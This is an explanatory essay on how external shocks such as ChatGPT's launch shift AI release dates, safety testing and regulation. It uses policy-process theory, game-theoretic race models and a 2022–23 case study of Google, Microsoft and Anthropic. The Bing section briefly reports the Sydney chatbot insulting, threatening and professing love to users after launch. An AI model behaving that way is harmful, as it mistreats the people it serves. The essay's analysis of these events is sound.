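# How external shocks shape the timing of AI releases, safety investment and restrictions

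## External shocks, policy windows and tests of timing claims

AI companies decide when to release new models, how much to test them first, and sometimes whether to hold them back. Governments decide whether to restrict them. Both follow plans, such as release schedules, budgets and parliamentary calendars. When they depart from a plan, they tend to attribute the change to a sudden event, such as a competitor's launch, a death, a security breach, a war or a fall in share prices. Sometimes this explanation is true. In other cases, they had already made the decision and the event gave them a better reason for it. Outside observers have difficulty telling these cases apart because they see only an event and a decision soon afterwards.

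An external shock is a sudden event outside the plan of the actor whose decision one wants to explain. The same event can be a shock to one actor and not to another. OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT in November 2022, but Google and the US Congress had no say in the date, so the release was an external shock to them. Nobody plans an accident, but the developer (the company that trained the model) learns something about its own work from it and may be legally responsible, so its reaction differs from that of a rival that reads about the accident in the news. The political scientist Thomas Birkland draws a similar line in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper he labels a work in progress. He separates disasters, which often come from outside, from crises, which organisations often create for themselves.

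The decisions in question are of three kinds:

- A *release* decision sets the date and the terms on which people outside the company can use a model, above all a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The developer may give it to selected users only (a limited release), or stop training, internal use or release until stated conditions hold (a pause).
- *Safety investment* is the money, staff, computing power or calendar time that a developer gives to testing, security, monitoring and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend.
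- A *restriction* is a government rule or order that limits what developers may build, sell or export.

Because calendar time counts as safety investment, deciding when to release a model often also means deciding how much to invest in safety. For example, a developer that brings a launch forward by three weeks without adding testers cuts three weeks of testing.

Political scientists often use "external shock" more loosely. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) notes that one school of policy research counts a recession or a turn in public opinion as an external shock, and another includes important court rulings. It is still worth requiring that a shock be sudden, because without a date for the shock nobody can measure how long the response took.

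### Kingdon's three streams

Most research on political timing starts from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon, an American political scientist, drew on interviews with people working on federal health and transport policy to explain why some problems reach the top of a government's agenda while most never do. He argued that problems, proposals and politics run as separate streams, each at its own speed, and that large changes happen when somebody joins them. He rejected the textbook sequence in which officials notice a problem, experts draw up the options and a minister picks the best one. Political scientists call his account the multiple streams framework.

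Officials can give serious attention to only a few of the many problems they could address. A problem gets their attention when a statistic worsens, an existing programme visibly fails, or a disaster or other striking event highlights it. Attention to even a big event fades unless the event reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds", in Kingdon's phrase, quoted in *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Officials also don't always respond to public concern. *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution (Signé, 2026), reports a 2024 study by Schiff that compared public attention to AI on social media with attention in Congress. Congress followed the public's attention to the economics of AI but not to its ethics.

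Proposals take far longer to develop. Civil servants, academics, interest groups and congressional staff circulate, criticise and trim ideas until they look technically feasible, affordable, compatible with specialists' values and acceptable to politicians. Public attention seldom lasts long enough for anyone to do this from scratch, so a proposal has to exist before the event that makes it useful. Kingdon also thought that officials may give a problem sustained attention only once they know a solution is available.

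The politics stream consists of elections, changes of minister, the balance of parties, pressure from organised interests and what politicians take to be the national mood. These affect whether the people with the power to decide have a motive to do so now.

A policy window is the short period in which all three are favourable at once. It opens when a problem arises, for instance after a disaster, or when the politics change, for instance after an election. Kingdon calls the person who uses the window a policy entrepreneur. This is someone inside or outside government who puts time, energy, reputation or money into a favoured proposal, holds it ready, and presents it as the answer to whatever problem has just come up. According to a summary of Kingdon by the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, windows usually close because the problem appears to have gone away, the crisis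 passes, a key person leaves, people conclude that the effort is getting nowhere, or no single proposal emerges from the competing ones. Cairney and Zahariadis say that most windows close before anyone has exploited them.

Later researchers split the policy window in two because many issues reach the agenda but go no further. Signé credits Herweg and colleagues with a version in which an agenda window produces a proposal and a separate decision window determines whether it becomes law. Party numbers and veto powers matter much more in the decision window. In a 2024 revision, Øvald argues that the agenda window yields only a commitment to act, and that bargaining over substance comes later. The distinction matters for measuring timing because a shock may produce a hearing within weeks but a statute only two years later, or never. A claim that the government responded quickly can therefore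 depend on which of the two is measured.

The framework supports one fairly sharp prediction about timing, which is that a government acting soon after a shock will use a proposal older than the shock. Where no worked-out proposal exists, we should expect speeches and inquiries but not much law. The framework also allows for windows that open on schedule, as they do with elections. It cannot be used to predict the date of the next accident, or to predict with much confidence whether a given entrepreneur will succeed. Cairney and Zahariadis concede that major change is hard to predict because it needs sustained attention, an acceptable solution and some willingness to compromise, all within a short time.

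Kingdon wrote about governments, so applying his scheme to a company's product launch is an analogy. It is a reasonable one, because he took his central idea from a 1972 paper by Cohen, March and Olsen about decisions inside organisations. In their "garbage can" model, people carry ready-made solutions around until a problem turns up that seems to call for them. A developer with a nearly finished model and a movable launch date fits that description fairly well, and a rival's launch can be the problem that prompts a release. Kingdon's account of politics applies less well, because a chief executive does not need a parliamentary majority, so a developer can act in days where a legislature needs months.

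Companies can also be policy entrepreneurs in this framework. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues (2025), who describe the large technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs". Khanal and colleagues say the firms draw attention to some AI issues and away from others, offer their own platforms as the remedy, and lobby and fund research to win support for it.

### Focusing events

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and even politicians' personal experiences, which is too broad to measure. In 1997 Birkland proposed a narrower definition that scholars of disaster policy still treat as the standard. Under this definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or group of people, and officials and the public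 learn of the event at virtually the same time.

The definition of a focusing event is much narrower than that of an external shock. A rival's product launch can disrupt a developer's whole schedule without harming anyone, so it is an external shock but usually not a focusing event. A statistic that worsens month by month doesn't qualify either, because the change isn't sudden. DeLeo and colleagues applied the same standard to COVID-19 and concluded that it did not match the classic definition, despite its effect on the news and on Congress.

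The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract or what will come of it. Researchers have found, though, that severe and sudden events tend to attract more attention. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that most such events changed the dominant issues on the agenda, but that the reaction of interest groups varied with the kind of event and the make-up of the policy community. Policy windows tend to open after experience with a run of similar events rather than after a single one. Two events close together can also alarm people more than either would alone, as happened when the anthrax letters came a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

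Birkland has argued that the effects of an event show up within two years, though he allows that some come and go much faster and others last longer. During that period, advocates of change hurry to attach their proposals to the event because they know the window is short. Opponents try to slow things down until the alarm has worn off and the drawbacks of acting have become clear. A long lag between an event and a law may therefore reflect successful delay by opponents rather than indifference.

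An event is also a poor guide to what the response will contain. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and underfunded prevention programmes. Congress eventually passed measures it could readily legislate, which were harsher penalties and more money for school security and violence prevention. Birkland uses the case to argue against his own earlier view that a focusing event clarifies the causes of a problem.

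### Long stability and sudden change

Kingdon's scheme does not easily explain why most policies hardly change most of the time. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed this in 1993 with a theory they named punctuated equilibrium, after the idea in evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. In their account, a small group of officials, legislators and industry representatives often holds a policy monopoly, which means it controls how people define an issue and whose views are heard. While the monopoly lasts, complaints have no effect and policy changes in small steps. The monopoly breaks when outsiders gain access to the decision, often by moving the issue to a different forum, such as from a specialist committee to a court or from a national government to a state. Outside attention is mostly critical, the criticism attracts more attention,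 and policy can then change a lot in a short time.

The theory therefore predicts many years of almost no change and a few years of large change. It also implies that two shocks of the same size can have very different effects, since much depends on how far the monopoly has already decayed. It does not predict when the monopoly will break. Because a shock that hits a weakened monopoly looks decisive, observers are likely to credit it with changes that were already well under way.

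AI policy is a young field, with less of a policy monopoly to break. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) described it as still flexible but expected it to become less so as public perceptions and the parties' interests settled. They called this a "closing window of opportunity", meaning one that closes over years. Kingdon's policy windows close in weeks or months, and arguments about AI often conflate the two senses.

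### The problem of hindsight

All three accounts are weakened by their reliance on hindsight. Birkland calls his own theory and Kingdon's "entirely retrodictive", meaning that analysts judge how focal an event was by what followed. If analysts identify a window only where a law passed, the claim that laws pass when windows open is true by definition and explains nothing. Critics have long made this complaint about multiple streams research, and loose use of the framework has not helped. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or standard chapters on the framework, but only 334 that applied it in earnest. An earlier review had found that researchers used the same terms without sharing definitions.

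Researchers can partly address this problem by stating in advance what would count as evidence. *From policy theory to application*, a draft guide for case studies by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, proposes observable conditions for each stream. The problem stream is ready when an indicator, an event or feedback has drawn officials' attention to a condition and somebody has persuaded them that it is a problem. The proposal stream is ready when at least one option meets the standards of feasibility, values, cost and political acceptability. The political stream is ready when an identifiable minister or influential legislator is working to assemble a majority. The guide also recommends studying windows that opened but led to no change. Without those cases, researchers can't tell how often a given kind of shock leads to change.

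### Four tests of a claim about timing

It is easy to claim that a shock moved a decision. Stix and Maas, for example, wrote that incidents of algorithmic discrimination, opacity and surveillance had "driven policy shifts" in AI, and cited a law on AI in job interviews and a Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves. They may be right, but they make the claim in one sentence and do not compare the dates of the incidents with those of the bills. Four checks would help to test such a claim.

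**The order of events.** An event can influence a decision only if it happens first. The relevant date is when the decision was made, which may be well before it was announced. For example, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, a package of police and intelligence powers, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The official commission on the attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004, so the Act could not have been based on its findings. Baumgartner and Jones judged that the growth of American nuclear power had almost ended by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people believe ended it.

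One test of a timing claim is whether the plan existed before the shock. According to Birkland, many of the Patriot Act's provisions, perhaps most, had been on the American right's wish list for years. The September 11 attacks made it possible to pass them. Old bills, consultation papers and committee reports can show that a government had an earlier plan. For a developer, the evidence includes published roadmaps, contracts, messages to customers and leaked schedules. The state of the product is also evidence, since a company cannot train and test a large model in the week after a rival's launch. However, developers publish few firm dates, and a plan may have existed even if nobody outside the company saw it.

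Herweg and colleagues recommend using speeches, memoirs and interviews as evidence of what decision-makers believed. They prefer interviews given during the process, before the speaker knew the outcome. In their example, Gerhard Schröder's German government had promised to reduce unemployment to a stated figure but turned to the problem only half a year before the next election. Remarks by Peter Hartz, who led the reform commission, suggest that the chancellor feared for his re-election, and they are good evidence partly because they do not flatter the chancellor.

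Most stated reasons for the timing of a decision make someone look better. A developer that rushed a launch may prefer to blame competition. One that is late because its model works badly, or because it lacks the computing power to serve it, may prefer to cite safety. A minister who has long wanted a restriction can use a new threat to justify it. An internal message written at the time, or an admission against the speaker's interests, should count for more than a press release.

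**Comparing developers that a shock affected with those it did not** guards against mistaking coincidence for a reaction, which is a serious danger in an industry with frequent launches. If unaffected developers released models at the same rate in the same weeks, the shock explains little. Suppose that a developer releases something every 20 days on average, at random intervals. The chance of at least one release in the nine days after any given date is 1 − e^(−9/20), or about 36 per cent, so a launch nine days after a rival's is weak evidence of a reaction. Formal models of racing and waiting can give reasons to expect a reaction, but they cannot show that a particular launch was one. There are few frontier developers, and a large shock reaches all of them at once, so the best available comparison is often the same developer's pace in the months before the shock.

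The tests differ in strength. The order of events can refute a timing claim but can never establish one. A stated reason establishes very little on its own. Rare but about as strong as the evidence gets is a case in which an actor had planned a firm date and then changed it, while comparable actors did not make a similar change.

When a shock did play some part in a decision, it may have changed the date, the content or only the justification. Sometimes *the date moved*. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Sometimes *the content changed*, so that the developer or the government did something it would not otherwise have done, such as running an extra round of testing, limiting release to a narrower group of users or writing a different rule. This is hard to show. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster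 does not prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws only put more money into existing programmes. Sometimes *only the justification changed*, and the decision came out on the planned day in the planned form, but the announcement opened with a new reason for it. A single decision can combine a moved date with changed content, though the Patriot Act is probably best read as a moved date with mostly old content.

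### Lag, shift and duration

Three measurements distinguish these results. The *lag* is the time from the shock to the decision attributed to it. The *shift* is the difference between a decision's planned and actual dates. The *duration* is how long a measure lasts before being lifted, weakened or reversed.

A hypothetical case shows the difference between lag and shift. A developer plans to launch a model on 30 June, a rival launches on 1 June, and the developer then launches on 10 June. The lag is 9 days, the time between the two launches. The shift is 20 days, because the developer launched that much earlier than planned. If the developer had always planned to launch on 10 June, the lag would still be 9 days but the shift would be zero. News reports usually give the lag, because both launch dates are public. The shift is a better measure of influence, but outsiders often don't know the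 planned date.

The 9-day lag may overstate how long managers in the invented company took to react, since they may have decided on 2 June and spent the next eight days on preparations. The 20-day shift alone is also not enough to determine what the company gave up. It may have cut 20 days of safety testing or marketing, or it may have already had a finished model and been holding it for a suitable date.

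To measure duration, suppose the same developer offers the model only to selected customers on 10 June and opens it to everyone on 10 July. The limit lasted 30 days. If the developer relaxes the limit in stages, each stage needs its own date. For a measure still in force, we can state only a minimum duration.

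## Strategic models of when to launch and when to wait

A developer with a nearly finished AI model can launch it now or keep testing it. More testing makes an accident less likely but gives a rival time to launch first. Governments face a similar choice in war when they decide whether to attack now or later, and whether to use a secret weapon or save it. Strategic models of these choices suggest when a shock should move a launch date earlier or later.

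### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

In the study of war, a window is a period in which one state's strength relative to another's is declining or about to decline. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack successfully, and a window of vulnerability is a growing exposure to attack. A state that expects to fall from dominance to weakness faces both at once. Kingdon's policy windows instead open when support for a proposal comes together.

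In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his 2018 lecture notes for MIT students, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that war becomes more likely as the relative power of states fluctuates more. A declining state that expects a war sooner or later would rather fight it while it is still strong. Even if it doesn't want a war, it takes more risks in diplomacy, because a war now looks less bad than a war later. It distrusts the rising state's promises, since that state can break them once it is stronger. It also hurries, which can cut negotiations short. One of his examples is the Soviet Union's talks with Finland in 1939.

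In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy argues that the strength of the motive for preventive war depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and how likely they think they are to win. Because these are forecasts, news can change the motive overnight even if the balance of forces stays the same. A developer with a shrinking lead makes similar forecasts about its rivals' progress and its own customers, and a rival's surprise launch can make all of them more pessimistic in a day.

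Van Evera distinguishes a window, which gives only the declining side a reason to hurry, from a first-move advantage, which gives both sides a reason because whichever moves first gains. AI developers can face either situation. If the first company to offer a new capability wins the headlines and the early customers, news that one developer is nearly ready should make all of them hurry. If the leader's margin is only shrinking, the same news should make the leader hurry, while the challenger can wait until its model is better.

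An important weakness of the analogy with war is that a state fights a preventive war to stop its adversary's rise, but launching a model does not stop a rival from training the next one. The launch may even help the rival by showing what is possible. By launching early, the leader gains only a few more weeks ahead and any customers who stay afterwards.

*Causes of War* examines five conditions that make war more likely. Van Evera argues that only one of them, false optimism about the outcome, is common today, though policymakers often believe in the other four, which include windows and first-move advantages. He cites Bismarck's remark that preventive war usually amounts to suicide from fear of death. Developers may well make the same mistake and rush to beat a launch that would have done them little harm. Their belief in a window is enough to explain the timing, though whether they were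 right matters for judging the decision.

### Axelrod's threshold rule

Research on surprise covers reasons to wait more fully. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, considers a government with a secret means of surprising an enemy, such as a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon. Using the resource risks revealing it, so the government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion. Britain faced this problem with its codebreaking in the Second World War. Axelrod cites one historian who believed that Britain had left Coventry exposed to a German air raid to protect the secret, but two others disputed this.

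His solution is a threshold rule. The government knows how much is at stake today and has some idea of how often larger stakes arise, but not when they will. It should set a minimum stake, wait while the stakes are below it, and use the resource the first time they reach it.

Axelrod illustrates the rule with a dice game in which the player keeps rolling until he accepts a roll. His figures fit a game where each roll costs $3.50 and the accepted roll pays $3 per spot. A player who always accepts the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises this to $8.25, the best possible average. A player who waits for a six loses $3 on average, because he pays for six rolls, or $21, to win $18.

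The rule maximises average winnings but does not account for risk aversion or the possibility that the player runs out of money while waiting. A small AI company would have to consider that possibility. Axelrod also showed that in a broader class of models the best rule need not be a threshold.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, later adapted the model to secret flaws in software, which an attacker can exploit until the target repairs them. They introduced two probabilities. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner does not use it now. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does use it now. For a threshold T, the value of the resource is

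V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Here p is the chance that a given year's stakes reach T, and G is the average gain when they do. The weight on next year's gains relative to this year's is w, which is 0.9 in the paper's examples.

Suppose that the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and that using the resource halves its chance of surviving. With a persistence of 0.1, the owner should use it at once, however low the stakes, because it will probably be worthless next year. With a persistence of 0.8, the owner should wait for stakes of at least 3, and with a persistence of 1, for at least 4. Greater stealth favors earlier use, because an owner who can use the resource repeatedly has less reason to save it. With persistence at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. Waiting is most valuable when the largest stakes are rare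 and far above the ordinary ones.

Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too early in 2010, when it abruptly halted exports of rare earths after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports of these materials, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China, so China had used up a means of pressure that it could probably have kept for years.

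An unreleased AI model usually has low persistence as a competitive asset, because several developers are working on similar methods and any of them may catch up. Axelrod and Iliev describe the same effect in the market for software flaws. The more people search for flaws, the more likely someone else is to find a given one, and the sooner whoever already knows of it should use it. A rival's launch is therefore a reason to lower the threshold for launching, because it shows that the lead will not last.

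Other parts of the model fit AI releases less well. Releasing an AI model does not use it up, since the developer can sell access to it for months, but the developer can use the surprise only once. Axelrod also assumes that the stakes do not depend on the actor's choice, as a codebreaker does not choose which battles matter. A developer can raise the stakes, for example by launching the day before a rival's announcement. A policy entrepreneur's ready-made bill fits the one-use model even worse. If its sponsors can bring it back after each failure without penalty, stealth equals persistence and they should try at every opportunity.

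Axelrod also warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large, because an opponent who behaves predictably in small matters may be saving surprises for a big one. By the same reasoning, a rival's record of routine updates is a poor guide to when it will release its most important model.

### The race to the precipice

The threshold rule does not include a choice about safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice in a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability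 1 − s and otherwise works.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Skimping on safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage when μ is small and a minor one when μ is large.

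Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it already had a 1/n chance of winning and a win is now ε more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

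If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins and chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It takes only as much risk as it needs to make competing not worthwhile for the second team.

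The following probabilities of disaster come from putting μ = 2 into their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

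Information has the most surprising effect, because the race is safest when teams have none. In the table, the risk of disaster is highest, or tied for highest, when teams have full information. But private information can be more dangerous than full information. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with full information.

A rival's launch is an external shock that reveals a capability, so the model's full-information case applies, in which the leader's safety level depends on its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader that believed it was 0.6 ahead and learns that it is only 0.2 ahead cuts its safety level from 0.6 to 0.2. A disappointing launch should raise the leader's safety level, because it shows the leader that its lead is large enough to allow more care. In the model, a rival's launch therefore reduces safety only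 if it shows that the rival is closer than the leader thought.

Armstrong and colleagues call the model simplified and suggest refinements, such as uncertain information about capabilities and levels of enmity that vary between teams. A reader in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested adding a government regulator. The reader also argued that an AI system may need to be safe in some respects to work in the real world, which would limit how much safety a team could give up to get ahead. The model also has only one race and one winner, whereas AI developers release new systems repeatedly and the company that comes second still has customers.

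### A worked launch date

The race model gives a safety level but no launch date. The following example, the author's own illustration with invented numbers, adds one.

Suppose that launching first is worth 100 points to a developer and launching second is worth 40. A rival launches at a constant weekly rate h, so the chance of still being first after t weeks is e^(−ht). The rival takes 20 weeks on average if h is 0.05 and just under 7 weeks if h is 0.15. Releasing the model untested would cause an expected harm of L points, which t weeks of testing cut to L·e^(−kt). With k = 0.2, each week of testing removes about 18 per cent of the remaining harm. The value of launching after t weeks is

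V(t) = 40 + 60e^(−ht) − L·e^(−kt)

Waiting has a cost and a benefit. At week t, the developer is losing expected prize money at a rate of 60h·e^(−ht) per week and reducing expected harm at a rate of Lk·e^(−kt) per week. It should launch when the two are equal, which gives

t = ln(Lk/60h) / (k − h)

When k > h, this formula applies if Lk > 60h, and the developer should launch immediately if Lk ≤ 60h.

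| Harm if untested (L) | Rival's weekly rate (h) | Best wait if delay is free | Best wait if delay costs 1 point a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 9.2 weeks | 6.7 weeks |
| 60 | 0.15 | 5.8 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 180 | 0.05 | 16.6 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| 180 | 0.15 | 27.7 weeks | 14.3 weeks |

If delay is free and L is 60, a developer that learns its rival is three times as fast as it had thought cuts testing from 9.2 weeks to 5.8. The expected harm at launch roughly doubles, from about 9 points to 19. An accident elsewhere in the industry can have the opposite effect. If it convinces the developer that an untested model would do three times as much harm, and h is still 0.05, the best wait rises from 9.2 weeks to 16.6.

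When the two changes are combined (L = 180 and h = 0.15), the faster rival surprisingly makes the developer wait longer, with a best wait of 27.7 weeks. By then the developer has less than a 2 per cent chance of being first. It has practically given up the first prize and keeps testing until almost no harm is left, because this model has no penalty for launching second and late. Launching then is worth 40.2 points, barely more than the second prize alone, but launching at week 10 would have been worth only 29.

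In general, a slightly faster rival shortens the developer's wait if its best launch date comes before the rival's average launch time, 1/h, and lengthens the wait if that date comes later. Early on, a faster rival increases what the developer stands to lose by waiting another week. Later, the developer has probably already lost the prize for launching first, so it has little reason to hurry.

Delay usually hurts the developer, though, because it has to keep paying its staff while its model becomes outdated and customers sign contracts with someone else. If each week of delay loses the developer 1 point, the longest wait in the table falls from 27.7 weeks to 14.3, and the rival's speed changes the wait by only about a week when L is 180. If each week loses 3 points, the surprising result disappears and the faster rival again shortens the wait, from 10.1 weeks to 9.8.

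The developer plans all of these dates before it knows when the rival will launch. Once the rival has launched, the developer has already lost the first prize, so it has less reason to hurry. Take a developer with L = 60, h = 0.15 and a delay cost of 1 point a week, which plans to launch after 2.7 weeks. If the rival launches in the first week, the developer should now test for 12.4 weeks in total. The original date would remain the best only if the delay cost were about 7 points a week. A developer that rushes out a model just after a rival's launch may therefore expect something that this example leaves out, such as a quick loss of customers or a third company about to launch, or it may already have had the model ready.

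The example also treats the rival's speed as fixed. If the rival is making the same calculation, each company's preparations can make the other expect an earlier launch, and both may cut their testing. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether mutual fear could drive two rational players towards attack in this way. Van Evera argues that such fear has almost never occurred between states, perhaps because states seldom see themselves as threats and so do not expect others to fear them. His explanation may apply less well to AI developers, which know that their competitors are trying to beat them and have good reason to assume that their competitors know the same about them.

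## ChatGPT and the launches and laws of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on its GPT-3.5 model, as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. More than a million people signed up within five days. The response surprised even OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. ChatGPT gave other developers a reason to launch sooner and governments a reason to restrain all AI developers. It did influence both groups, but several of the decisions that people credited to it had begun before it existed.

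OpenAI may itself have released ChatGPT when it did because it feared a rival. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release a stronger model, GPT-4, in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, some executives began to worry that a competitor would release a chatbot first, and they told staff to get one ready using an older model. ChatGPT came out 13 days later. No competitor launched a comparable product in those weeks, so if the report is right, the worry alone was enough to change OpenAI's schedule.

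### Google's code red and Bard

Three weeks after the release, Grant and Metz, two New York Times reporters, wrote that Google's management had declared a "code red". They had obtained a memo and an audio recording, which showed that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google had reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products until a company conference expected in May. Pichai later said that he was not the one who used the phrase "code red", but Fortune (2023) pointed out that he did not deny the episode. (Three years later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red of his own over Google's Gemini models, as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025).)

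Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) said that "trusted testers" would get it first and the public "in the coming weeks". Google began to let in users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release (*Try Bard and share your feedback*).

Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had announced in May 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). In August 2022, Google had begun to let small numbers of people try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google therefore had a working model and was moving slowly towards a release before ChatGPT launched, but it had announced no date for a public chatbot.

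Google's managers told staff at a company meeting in December 2022 that they were being cautious because a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation more than a small company's, CNBC reported. Grant and Metz give a less flattering reason. Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of Google's revenue, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has little reason to click on an advertisement. Both reasons still applied in February, but waiting had become riskier because a competitor now had the users.

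This is good evidence that ChatGPT led Google to release a chatbot sooner. ChatGPT came first, internal records from the time mention it, and Google's pace then changed sharply. Google had not opened a chatbot to the general public in the 18 months between announcing LaMDA and the release of ChatGPT, but it did so less than four months afterwards. Nobody outside Google knows how much sooner this was, because they don't know when, or whether, Google would otherwise have released one.

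In early January, the press reported that Microsoft wanted to add OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine by the end of March. Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's launch event, although few people could use Bard until late March. Fortune (2023) attributed Bard to pressure from ChatGPT's popularity, but that pressure probably does not explain the exact day of the announcement, which makes most sense as an attempt to get ahead of Microsoft.

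The code red also changed how Google reviewed its products. A company presentation that the New York Times saw in January 2023 described a "Green Lane", a fast track that pushed fairness and ethics reviewers to approve products more quickly. Google also planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Altman wrote on Twitter that this obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful. Together with the reassignment of Trust and Safety staff, the fast track suggests that Google sped up partly by cutting safety investment, though nobody has published how many days of review it saved.

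In its hurry, Google published promotional material for Bard that falsely claimed the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February.

### Microsoft's Bing

Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing on 7 February 2023, 69 days after ChatGPT. Google's lag was almost the same, but the two companies' projects had very different histories. *Building the New Bing*, a post by Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, dates Microsoft's project to the summer of 2022, when OpenAI showed the company its next model. Ribas's team then built a system that gave the model fresh results from Bing's index, so it could answer questions about recent events.

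Ribas had a reason to present the product as a long-planned achievement, but other evidence supports him. According to the news report *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*, Microsoft had tested a chatbot internally named Sydney on users in India since late 2021. Microsoft also confirmed to the New York Times in 2024 that some of its early tests of Bing had used a version of the model that became GPT-4, without prior approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. These tests took place in 2022, so if Microsoft skipped a safety step, it did so without pressure from ChatGPT's success.

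ChatGPT may still have brought Microsoft's launch forward, and it certainly drew more attention to it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told an interviewer that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. But Microsoft never published an earlier launch date, so we can't measure any shift. Google is a much better example of a developer that reacted to ChatGPT.

Bing also shows that months of testing may achieve little if nobody acts on the results. Users in India had reported in November 2022 that Sydney was rude. After the February launch, journalists and other early users drew insults, threats and declarations of love from it. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 questions a day. Ribas wrote that very long chats could confuse the model, and that his team had learned more from two weeks with real users than from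 several months in the lab. Microsoft began to relax the limits after four days.

### Claude and GPT-4

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, the company said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it had since started to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. It released Claude more widely on 14 March.

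On this account, Anthropic held Claude back because a release would have shown competitors what was possible and sped up the race. Once ChatGPT was public, holding Claude back did little to prevent that. The argument is coherent and fits the threshold rule for surprise, since a secret loses its value once a competitor reveals the same thing. But Anthropic published this explanation months afterwards, and it makes both the wait and the launch look responsible. The company was also young and needed customers and investors, and it may have lacked the staff and computing power to serve the public in 2022. No public document from that year sets a date or a condition for release. ChatGPT probably affected the timing, but the evidence is weaker than it is for Google.

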